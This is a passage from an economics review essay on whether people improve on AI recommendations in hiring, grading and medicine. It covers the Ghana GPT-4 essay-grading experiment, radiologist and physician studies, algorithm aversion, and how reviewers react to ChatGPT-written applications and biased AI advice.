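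The first row below repeats the success rates for everyone invited. The other rows give the share of the highest-ranked applicants in each arm who received an offer, counting anyone who didn't attend as not receiving one.

| Applicants | Human-only | Assisted | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 35% | 38% | 42% |
| Top 50 | 32% | 40% | 49% |
| Top 30 | 31% | 43% | 57% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 61% | 71% |

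In the human-only column, the success rate doesn't rise with rank, so an applicant in the evaluators' top ten was no more likely to receive an offer than anyone else they invited. In the automated column it does rise, as it should if the grades carry information about the applicants. Automation has a higher success rate than the human-only arrangement in all three ranked groups, by margins that chance would not easily explain. These results are the experiment's best evidence that GPT-4 judged the essays better than the evaluators did, and they don't depend on generous marking.

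The comparison with assistance is much less certain. Automation is ahead in every row, but none of the differences in the ranked groups is statistically distinguishable from zero. The groups are small, with only 63 people in the "top 10" row even though ties put more than ten from each arm into it. The assisted arm also had nearly twice as many applications, so its top 50 were roughly the best 15% of its applicants, compared with the best 29% in the automated arm. Automation led even though this should have favoured assistance. It may well select better than assisted evaluators do, but it would take a much larger experiment to establish this.

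Among people who attended the assessment day, the correlation between essay grade and score on the day was 0.35 in the automated arm, 0.16 in the assisted arm and 0.07 in the human-only arm. These figures somewhat exaggerate the differences, because evaluators working alone had already removed the applicants they graded low, and a correlation tends to shrink when one end of the range is missing.

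The researchers also used both grades together to predict scores on the day for all 247 attendees. GPT-4's grade was a clear predictor. The evaluators' unaided grade added little at first, but became a significant predictor once the researchers added controls, including which evaluator had done the grading. This is probably because some evaluators mark more harshly than others, which obscures the information in their grades. The analysis could not establish that GPT-4's grades predicted better than the evaluators'. If both contain some information, averaging them might predict better than using either alone, but no arm of the experiment combined them by formula.

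### How evaluators used the recommendations

The difference between assistance and automation has to come from overrides, and evaluators often overrode GPT-4. An evaluator's first grade matched GPT-4's on 36% of essays. GPT-4's grade was higher on 56% and lower on 8%. In 80.6% of the cases where the two differed, the evaluator's final grade still didn't match GPT-4's.

The 80.6% includes partial moves towards GPT-4's grade. Evaluators revised their first grade in 28.5% of disagreements, usually by a single point, and often stopped short of GPT-4's grade. Final grades matched GPT-4's on about 48% of essays, up from 36% before revisions.

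Evaluators were much more willing to lower GPT-4's grade than to raise it. They overrode it 86.8% of the time when it was higher than their own and 44.9% of the time when it was lower. At least part of this difference has a sensible explanation. If an evaluator notices that GPT-4 usually gives higher grades than she does, a high grade from it is weak evidence that an essay is good, while a low one is unusual and worth a second look. Discounting the high grades would be reasonable if her own grades were otherwise sound, but in this case the evaluators' grades hardly predicted success.

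Many of these overrides did not change whether the applicant passed, but others did. GPT-4's average grade was practically the same in the assisted arm as in the others, so it would have passed about 93% of the applicants there too. The evaluators passed 66%, which means they rejected roughly a quarter of the applicants in that arm against GPT-4's recommendation.

Cowgill's method gives an estimate of how those people would have done. Dividing the difference in offers between the automated and assisted arms by the difference in invitations gives

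(38.9 − 25.3) / (92.6 − 66.2) ≈ 51%.

Assisted evaluators rejected some applicants whom GPT-4 had recommended. About half of these applicants would have received an offer if invited, compared with 38% of those the evaluators did invite. This calculation assumes that evaluators rarely passed anyone whom GPT-4 had rejected. The estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

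At 51%, a rejection was right about half the time, so these overrides were worthwhile only if missing a good teacher was no worse for the organisation than wasting an invitation. Even if the true figure is 20%, they were worthwhile only if missing a good teacher was less than four times as bad as wasting an invitation. About half of those invited never attend, partly because the organisation sets fixed dates at short notice, so many of the wasted invitations do it very little harm.

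An override can follow the rubric correctly and still make hiring worse. Evaluators and GPT-4 disagreed most about the question that asks how the organisation's core beliefs resonate with the applicant. Under the rubric, an answer that refers to none of those beliefs gets a 1, which is close to a matter of fact. Evaluators gave a 1 to 37% of the answers, and GPT-4 to only 6%. In a smaller set of applications that two evaluators graded independently, both gave a 1 to 24% of the answers to this question. GPT-4 was probably applying the rubric loosely on this question, and an evaluator who refused to raise her 1 may have been right about the grade. But whether applicants mention the core beliefs may not predict well how they will teach a mock lesson.

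Evaluators often disagreed about how to grade the essays. The researchers gave about 100 applications to a second evaluator, and the two evaluators gave the same grade to only 44% of the answers. When GPT-4 graded the same essays again, it repeated its grade nearly 80% of the time. An evaluator who disagreed with GPT-4's grade would often have disagreed with a colleague's too.

Consistent grades aren't necessarily correct. Another of the paper's measures tests whether answers with the same grade resemble each other in content more than answers with different grades do. They did so strongly for GPT-4 and hardly at all for unaided evaluators, except on the question about core beliefs. This shows that GPT-4 treated similar texts similarly, but a model could do that while rewarding features that don't matter in a teacher.

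Grading also took 13% to 17% longer with assistance. Evaluators working alone spent an average of 170 seconds on each answer. Those who knew a recommendation was coming spent about 10% less time on their first reading, but afterwards they spent more than the time they had saved. Nearly all of the extra time went on answers where their grade differed from the recommended one, probably because they reread parts of those answers, though they usually kept their own grade in the end.

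### Essays written by ChatGPT

The assisted evaluators had a particular reason to distrust GPT-4's grades. Many applicants had used ChatGPT, which became widely available a few months before they applied, to write their essays. To estimate how many, the researchers used a commercial detector called Pangram Text and counted an essay as LLM-written if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. They also ran the detector on essays from spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none scored above 44%, so false alarms should be rare. This test doesn't measure how many LLM-written essays the detector missed.

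By this measure, an LLM wrote 45% of the essays. About 60% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, and 32% submitted applications in which an LLM wrote every essay. The LLM-written essays were 11% longer than the others and harder to read. They were also 55% less likely to include specific details such as the applicant's university.

The organisation had asked for essays partly because they were hard to write, so a good one would indicate motivation as well as ability. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* explains that such a signal is credible only if producing it takes knowledge and effort that some candidates have and others lack. An evaluator might reasonably think that a fluent ChatGPT essay reveals little about the person who submitted it. The rubric, however, included no instruction to consider who or what had written the text.

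Evaluators graded LLM-written essays 0.28 points higher than other essays, and GPT-4 graded them 0.45 points higher. The evaluators' gap was similar to GPT-4's at first, but it roughly halved as they worked through more applications, presumably because they had learned to recognise the style.

In the assisted arm, evaluators overrode GPT-4 on about 58% of LLM-written essays and 50% of the others. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4 was especially generous to LLM-written essays, which left more room for disagreement. But when evaluators disagreed with GPT-4, they were also less willing to adopt its grade for LLM-written essays, overriding it 84% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. Some evidence suggests that this resistance grew with experience, though the evidence that the override rate itself rose is weak.

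Evaluators who saw a rationale followed GPT-4's advice more often on essays that people had written themselves, but not on LLM-written ones. Awuah and colleagues suspect that the rationale made it plain that GPT-4 was ignoring who wrote the essay, which would have given evaluators who thought authorship mattered a reason to disregard the whole explanation. Awuah's abstract attributes the overrides more broadly to a belief that the AI could not distinguish between signals of teacher quality.

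The offer rates differ by type of application:

| Share of applicants who received an offer | Human-only | Assisted | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications written entirely by an LLM (220) | 20% | 16% | 43% |
| All other applications (477) | 21% | 29% | 37% |

In the automated arm, where nearly everyone got through, people who had let an LLM write their whole application were at least as likely to receive an offer as everyone else. They showed no sign on the assessment day of being lazy or unsuited to teaching. By that standard, the organisation lost good candidates because of the evaluators' suspicion.

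Automation beat assistance by 27 points among applications written entirely by LLMs, which evaluators were most suspicious of. Among the rest, it led by only 7 points, which could be due to chance. Awuah and colleagues conclude that evaluators' resistance to LLM-written essays explains much of why assistance failed.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thinner than the table suggests. The top row rests on about 60 applications in the automated arm and 100 in the assisted arm. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the 27-point and 7-point gaps is at the edge of what chance could produce. The researchers also had not registered this comparison in advance. Applicants chose whether to use an LLM, and those who did were more likely to be first-time applicants, to apply late and to have no personal referral. Evaluators may have been reacting to something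 else about their essays, such as the lack of specific detail.

The finding may also become outdated quickly. Applicants in 2023 were among the first to have ChatGPT, so using it may have shown initiative. If nearly everyone uses an LLM, the essays could become too similar for a person or a model to rank.

### The cost of extra interviews

For every 100 applications, automation sent about 20 more people to the assessment day than the human-only arrangement did, and produced about 11 more hires. The assessment day takes up a full day for each applicant and occupies several assessors, but automation did not increase the number of people assessed per hire. That number was 1.8 in the automated arm, 1.9 in the human-only arm and 2.0 in the assisted arm. Automation also saved about 17 minutes of grading per application. Awuah and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ where interviewing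 a weak candidate is more expensive.

The number of available posts may matter more than the cost of interviews. Lead for Ghana usually takes between 50 and 150 fellows a year, but hiring from all 697 applicants at the automated arm's rate would have produced about 183. According to the paper, anyone who averages 50 on the assessment day automatically gets an offer, whereas according to the AEA RCT Registry entry, offers go to the highest scorers until the posts run out. An employer that would otherwise leave posts empty benefits from every extra good candidate. Once the posts are full, extra candidates only give the employer a better group to choose from, so the 73% increase in hires no longer measures the benefit. The comparison of top-ranked applicants is then the better guide, and automation's advantage over assistance in that comparison is uncertain.

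The data also end when applicants accept the job, so they do not cover how well the new fellows taught or whether they stayed for the two years. If the assessors rewarded the same polish that GPT-4 rewarded in the essays, applicants from the automated arm would do well at the assessment without being better teachers. This is less of a concern than it would be with an interview alone, because the assessment included a mock lesson and a group activity.

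The experiment tested only one fairly bare form of assistance. Evaluators saw a grade, and half the time a rationale, but no evidence on screen that GPT-4's grades predicted success better than their own. In VoxDev's *What role can (should) economists play in shaping the future of AI?* (2025), Yanagizawa-Drott argues that assistance has to be designed around what people do well and could include feedback, which most professions lack. According to the same interview, the organisation's reviewers had often been overburdened and not always thorough, so an employer whose reviewers have more time and better training might gain less from replacing them.

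## Why do evaluators reject good recommendations?

Awuah and colleagues think assistance failed in Ghana largely because evaluators were suspicious of essays written by ChatGPT. Evaluators can also reject good advice because they weigh it wrongly, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, distrust anything labelled AI, or worry about how following a machine will make them look. Researchers have mostly tested these other causes on doctors and online workers, so applying them to recruiters and graders takes some guesswork.

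### Weighing the evidence wrongly

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, used only the X-ray to estimate the probability that a patient had each of several conditions. For some patients the radiologists also saw the clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which is the kind of private information that is supposed to justify human review. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

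The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best statistical combination of its prediction and a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history cut their average error by 4%. The radiologists did move their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. This improved their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when the AI was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out.

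More information should not make someone's decisions worse on average if she weighs it correctly. The correct rule is easiest to state in odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or simply 4. An evaluator who has formed her own odds should multiply them by the *likelihood ratio* of the algorithm's prediction, which is how many times as often the algorithm makes that prediction when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

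log(odds after seeing the prediction) = log(own odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio has to come from cases that look the same to the evaluator. If she has read the same essay as the algorithm, she has already taken into account part of the information in the algorithm's score.

To measure how far the radiologists departed from this rule, Agarwal and colleagues put a weight on each term:

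log(odds after seeing the prediction) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly has d = b = 1. The radiologists' weights were d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the correct weight. The version of the model that best fitted their answers also included a second mistake, in which they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both drew on the same X-ray.

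Suppose an evaluator reads an application and gives the applicant a 50% chance of being good, or odds of 1. She then learns that the applicant passed a separate job test, which good applicants pass nine times as often as others. The correct odds are now 9, a 90% chance. If she gives the test result a weight of 0.26 instead of 1, she multiplies her odds by 9^0.26, or about 1.8, and arrives at 64%. If she interviews only people with at least a 70% chance, she rejects someone she should have interviewed.

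The score could instead come from an LLM that has read the same application. Among all applicants, good ones get this score three times as often as others. But among those whose applications impress the evaluator as much as this one did, good applicants usually score even higher, and they get this score only half as often as the others. Her odds that the applicant is good should therefore fall from 1 to 0.5, a 33% chance. If she treats the score as independent evidence and again gives it a weight of 0.26, she multiplies her odds by 3^0.26, or about 1.3, and her estimate rises to 57%.

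An evaluator who gives the algorithm too little weight adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but not far enough. She loses some of the algorithm's benefit, but as long as she weighs her own judgement correctly, she cannot do worse than she would without it. She can adjust in the wrong direction, however, if she treats the algorithm's information as independent of her own when the two overlap. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the AI's prediction was misleading in this way in 22.5% of the radiologists' assessments, and in those cases assistance increased their average error.

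The exact weights are less certain than the general pattern. The researchers did not preregister this model, and the weight on the AI is 0.53 in a version that fully allows for the overlap. Radiologists also differed, and 48% improved with assistance. Few seem to have consciously distrusted the AI, since only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich tested the second mistake more directly in *AI adoption by human experts* (2026). They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of hypothetical patients who might have a urinary tract infection. In one part of the experiment, the physicians saw both an AI tool's prediction and the result of a dipstick, a quick urine test. The researchers told some physicians, with a reminder on every screen, that the AI had already used the dipstick result. They told the others that the two were independent. Both groups changed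 their estimates by almost the same amount, but if they had weighed the evidence correctly, the first group would have changed theirs by 7.3 percentage points less than the second.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. They compared the three options at each level of the AI's prediction, counting both wrong diagnoses and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. When the AI's prediction was strong evidence that a condition was absent, assistance helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still and cost nothing. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, but seeing its prediction made them worse. Even if missing a diagnosis is extremely harmful, the best policy for the condition they examined most closely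 sends only about half of cases to a radiologist, mostly without the AI. If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with assistance.

Neither experiment involved recruiters or graders. Overlap could be a bigger problem for them when the algorithm reads exactly what they read, as GPT-4 did in Ghana, and a smaller one with a job test that collects new facts. The Ghanaian evaluators tended to move only part of the way towards GPT-4's grade, which looks like underweighting. But they gave grades, not probabilities, so their answers can't be compared with the formula in the same way.

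### Seeing the algorithm make a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is narrower than a general reluctance to take an algorithm's advice. Participants in the experiments chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. In some of the experiments, the task was to predict how well MBA students would do, based on their applications. This is close to an admissions decision, but the participants were not admissions staff.

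Later experiments suggest that people don't always react this way, and that they also reject algorithms for other reasons. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked people to classify blurred pictures and then showed them an AI's answer. To keep one bad recommendation from putting them off, Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time but might miss pictures that people find easy. Under ordinary conditions, participants adopted the AI's answer in 79% of the rounds in which it differed from theirs. This was reasonable, since their own first answers were right only 47% of the time. However, about a third of the Danish physicians who received predictions from an AI tool largely ignored them, even though the tool was hypothetical and they could never have seen it fail.

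Expertise may make people less willing to accept advice. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), participants who did better on practice questions were less likely to change their answers to match the AI's. The paper cites earlier work in which experts were more averse to algorithms than laypeople. But more able people have less to gain from advice and should follow it less often, so their lower adoption rate is weak evidence of a mistake.

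Experts can also accept a lot of advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), the share of primary care physicians' treatment plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% after the physicians saw an AI's recommendation. They improved 25.5% of their plans and made 3.0% worse. They left their first plan unchanged in 22.1% of the cases typical of their own clinics, but in only 7.5% of specialist cases, where they presumably felt less sure. These results show that physicians can do better with AI assistance than alone, but they don't show that assistance beats adopting the AI's plans unedited.

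Recruiters and graders rarely find out whether a recommendation was wrong, so they would lose trust mostly when a score looks wrong to them. For example, an evaluator in Ghana who thought GPT-4 was too lenient on the question about core beliefs might have stopped trusting its other grades too. This is only a guess, because the experiment did not vary which of GPT-4's errors the evaluators saw.

### The same accuracy with an AI label

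In the main part of their experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether physicians respond less to information because it comes from an AI. Each physician read six case descriptions and estimated the probability of an infection before and after seeing a test result. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see results from either a dipstick or an AI tool, and told those in the AI group to assume the tool had clinical approval. They described both tests as detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of patients without one.

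A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a negative one has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. A physician whose initial estimate is 50% should move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one, whether the result comes from the dipstick or the AI. In practice, physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points for the dipstick and by 7.6 points (41%) less for the AI.

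Much of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34% of physicians changed their estimate by less than three points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The remaining physicians responded as strongly to a positive AI result as to a positive dipstick, but too little to a negative AI result. They treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative, although the negative result is stronger evidence. Danish physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick is good evidence against an infection, but they seem not to have realized that the same reasoning applied to a new tool with the same error rates. They were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

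Physicians who ignored the AI tended to write that they did not trust it or could not see how it reached its answer. Those who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on. Nobody mentioned legal liability, perhaps because Danish physicians rarely face malpractice suits. The two groups did not differ systematically in age, gender, familiarity with generative AI or the quality of their prescribing, but those who used the AI tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations more.

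Physicians had used dipsticks for years but had never seen this AI tool, so the experiment cannot fully separate distrust of AI from caution about anything new. The AI also drew on the patient's medical history, some of which physicians had already read in the case description. By the rule for combining evidence, they should therefore have changed their estimates somewhat less in response to the AI than to a fresh urine test of equal accuracy. This overlap probably explains little of the gap, since physicians barely adjusted for it even with a reminder on the screen.

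Cowgill's screeners approved more of the flagged applicants once they knew that an algorithm had recommended them, so the label did not stop them from taking the advice. But recruiters and graders might have found the same recommendation more persuasive if they had been told it came from a colleague, and neither Cowgill nor Awuah and colleagues tested this.

### Being seen to follow a machine

An evaluator may reject a recommendation she thinks is right, because agreeing with a machine too often might make her seem lazy or unnecessary. Almog (2025) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* with 450 freelance workers, who sorted images into categories with help from an AI. An HR specialist would then review their results, and 30% of the workers would be invited to do the job again for double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only how accurate they had been. Others knew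 that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. All of them knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same AI-assisted task, so they had no obvious reason to look independent.

Workers whose use of the AI was visible adopted its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They were no better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track record did not remove the effect.

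Workers seem to have worried most about looking unsure of their own judgement. After the task, they chose which quality they wanted the employer's public feedback to emphasise. More than twice as many chose confidence in their judgement when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI. Their worry had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. Raters marked a worker down slightly more for adopting three extra recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

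People can reject more AI recommendations when they expect someone to judge their use of AI, even if no job or money depends on that judgment. In Almog's picture experiment, all 220 participants had agreed to a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This group adopted the AI's answer in about 39.5% of all rounds, compared with 44% in the other group, and its accuracy was 78.2% instead of 80.9%. Expecting the comparison therefore led to 4.5 more rejections and 2.7 fewer right answers per 100 rounds, an average loss of 0.6 right answers per extra rejection. The effect was concentrated among participants who were not white, but this finding was exploratory and based on small groups.

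These workers were labelling images, not judging job applicants or essays. Almog expects the effect to be stronger in work that people associate with intelligence, and among colleagues who will meet again. That is plausible, especially if an employer treats a low override rate as a sign that a recruiter isn't doing her job. But concern about appearances can also make people more likely to follow the algorithm. Almog cites evidence that judges may use an algorithm's recommendation to deflect blame for a mistake that the public will see. Almog also cites a study of child protection in which AI recommendations improved decisions after managers encouraged staff to use them.

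### Suspicion of AI-written applications

An evaluator can also reject a recommendation because she distrusts the material the algorithm scored. This cause has the most evidence from hiring, although applicants in Ghana were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT. Whether the evaluators' suspicion there was reasonable depends partly on how much an AI-written application reveals about the applicant.

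In the 2023 experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a start-up, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it. About 800 evaluators with hiring or investing experience estimated the probability that each writer was experienced in the field. The evaluators knew which pitches had been written with the option of using ChatGPT. Their errors were 4% to 9% larger for those pitches, depending on the measure.

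ChatGPT made the pitches better on average but also more alike. The researchers explain this with a simple model:

quality of pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

Pitches become less informative if ChatGPT helps novices more than experts, because the gap between them narrows. If it helps experts much more, the gap widens and pitches become more informative. ChatGPT helped novices slightly more overall. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, perhaps because the experts knew the English terms of their field and could give it better instructions. There is some evidence that evaluators judged these writers more accurately when the writers had access to ChatGPT.

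The evaluators were not good at this task even without ChatGPT. Half of the writers had experience in the field, so answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25. The actual average was 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it. The evaluators' estimates contained some information about who was experienced, but the evaluators were too confident in them.

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, found a similar loss of information in cover letters. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Without knowing who had used it, recruiters from those companies rated that group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, though the estimate is imprecise. The weakest letters improved most, which made the letters a poorer guide to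 ability. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the writers. They cared most about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT did not measurably improve either. It cut spelling and grammar errors by more than a third but made the letters harder to read.

The researchers then showed some of these letters to 401 other recruiters, who did no better than chance at identifying the writers with access to ChatGPT. A recruiter who marks down letters that sound like ChatGPT may therefore penalise many people who didn't use it. The Ghanaian evaluators seem to have been better at recognising AI-written essays, perhaps because ChatGPT had written many of those essays in full, whereas the Dutch students had often used it to research the company or revise a draft. Telling recruiters which letters had involved ChatGPT did not change their ratings on average. Among the best letters, however,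 they preferred the ones written without it and were more likely to invite those writers to the next stage.

An evaluator may have better reason to doubt an LLM's score than to doubt the applicant. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the letters without telling it which ones it had helped write, and it consistently scored those letters higher. Some of that difference may reflect real improvements, since the companies' recruiters also preferred them. Still, the result is a reason to discount an LLM's high score for text that an LLM probably wrote.

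But this doesn't justify the evaluator relying on her own reading instead, because if an essay reveals less about the person who submitted it, her grade for it is less informative too. A better response is to give the essay less weight and look for other evidence. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, evaluators were willing to pay 6% to 9% more for a background check or market research when writers could use ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey about hiring, they most often wanted an interview as evidence. The Ghanaian applicants lost their interview when an evaluator rejected them against GPT-4's advice.

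## When do evaluators accept bad recommendations or apply good ones unevenly?

The evaluators in Ghana rejected recommendations that would have brought in good teachers. Evaluators can also approve an algorithm's errors, or follow its advice for some applicants while overruling the same advice for others.

### Less reason to pay attention

A reviewer who expects the algorithm to be right has little reason to read closely. Dell'Acqua turns this idea into a model. An applicant is either good or bad, and the algorithm gives a score s between 0 and 1. The reviewer can rely on the score alone, or she can study the application, which costs her effort C but always reveals the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, studying the application is worth 1 − C, and relying on the score is worth her chance of being right without studying it. She therefore studies an application only when

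C < P(good, given s) < 1 − C.

With C = 0.1, she reads when the score puts the applicant's chance of being good between 10% and 90%, and otherwise follows the algorithm. A more accurate algorithm leaves fewer applicants in that range, so she reads less.

In the model, good applicants' scores have the density a × s^(a−1) and bad applicants' scores have the density a × (1 − s)^(a−1), where a measures the algorithm's precision. If half of the applicants are good and C is 0.1, the model gives these results:

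| Precision (a) | Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Applications the reviewer studies | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 16 |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 7 |

Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 75% to 87.5% makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the reviewer stops reading applications she would have judged correctly. Her choice is reasonable, since the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. An employer who pays for her time might agree.

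The model depends heavily on the assumption that a reviewer who makes an effort is always right. Under that assumption, algorithm aversion can only improve decisions, because it makes her read more. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases where the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer and she wrongly trusts herself.

### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey that had also tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

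Each recruiter was randomly assigned no algorithm, one that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or one that always gave the right answer. The instructions told recruiters how accurate their algorithm was. They judged four résumés without help and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 résumés, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

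| Algorithm | Decisions that matched its advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm were right slightly more often than those with the 85% one, but the gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The evidence is a little stronger on a ten-point scale that also accounts for recruiters' confidence. The group with the weaker algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

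The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about 50% longer on each résumé than recruiters with no algorithm, while those with the 85% algorithm spent about the same time as recruiters with none. Being told that an algorithm was wrong a quarter of the time seems to have made people more careful, and the better algorithm doesn't seem to have made them lazier than they would have been without it.

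Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may get better results by giving its recruiters a less accurate algorithm, but this only compares two ways of assisting recruiters. Full automation would have done better than either, because the 85% algorithm was about ten percentage points more accurate on its own than the recruiters who used it.

Rough estimates from the published figures show how the recruiters lost those ten points. Out of 100 recommendations from the 85% algorithm, they overrode about 26. Around eight of these overrides fixed an error, and 18 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The recruiters accepted about seven of the algorithm's 15 errors, so rejecting good recommendations lowered their accuracy more than accepting bad ones. If they had approved every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time.

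The recruiters agreed with the weaker algorithm on only 53% of applicants, which is puzzling. If a recruiter is right 72% of the time, an algorithm is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on about 61% of applicants even if the recruiter ignores the advice. Because the actual agreement was lower, the same calculation for these recruiters' overrides would not be trustworthy.

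Experienced recruiters gained less from the more accurate algorithms. The always-right algorithm raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points among the roughly 72% who reported considerable recruitment experience, and by 16.8 points among the others. The 85% algorithm raised it by 1.0 point for the experienced group and 2.5 for the others, and the 75% algorithm by 3.1 and 0.4 points, respectively. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters' tendency to think for themselves, which helps when the advice is poor but hurts when it is excellent. The results fit that explanation, but the figures for the two imperfect algorithms are too imprecise to establish the pattern.

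People may not get better at spotting bad recommendations with practice. In The Parliament Magazine, a group of researchers describe their own experiment, in which participants failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Advice that favours one group

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers notice when an algorithm discriminates. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated the work histories of these four as similarly good. The fifth candidate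 was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés, and also tested the reverse bias. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

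The researchers left out the 15% of rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, they favoured the white candidates 49% of the time both without advice and with neutral advice. When the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, it favoured them 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the bias was severe, participants favoured the same group as the AI about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs.

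The candidates were about equally good and nothing in their résumés showed the AI's advice to be wrong, so following it was a reasonable way to break a tie and not quite automation bias. The bias was also hard to see from a single round, because an unbiased algorithm that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both white candidates one time in six. Someone comparing many rounds could have recognised the pattern, but each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. The experiment therefore shows that people who review one decision at a time can pass on an algorithm's bias, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if they knew about the bias.

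Even participants who rated the biased recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly preferred non-white candidates. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that evaluators' stated distrust of advice doesn't reliably predict how they will act.

Wilson and colleagues also gave participants an implicit-association test, which measured how strongly they associated race with social status by comparing how quickly they sorted words and pictures under different category pairings. Some took it before screening candidates and others afterwards. Taking it first seemed to shift choices away from racial stereotypes by about 13%. Participants chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs and Asian candidates less often for low-status jobs. The effect of task order depended on job status,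 but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies another experiment, but it is too weak to justify buying the test as training. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices.

### Professionals who knew the advice could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had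 done.

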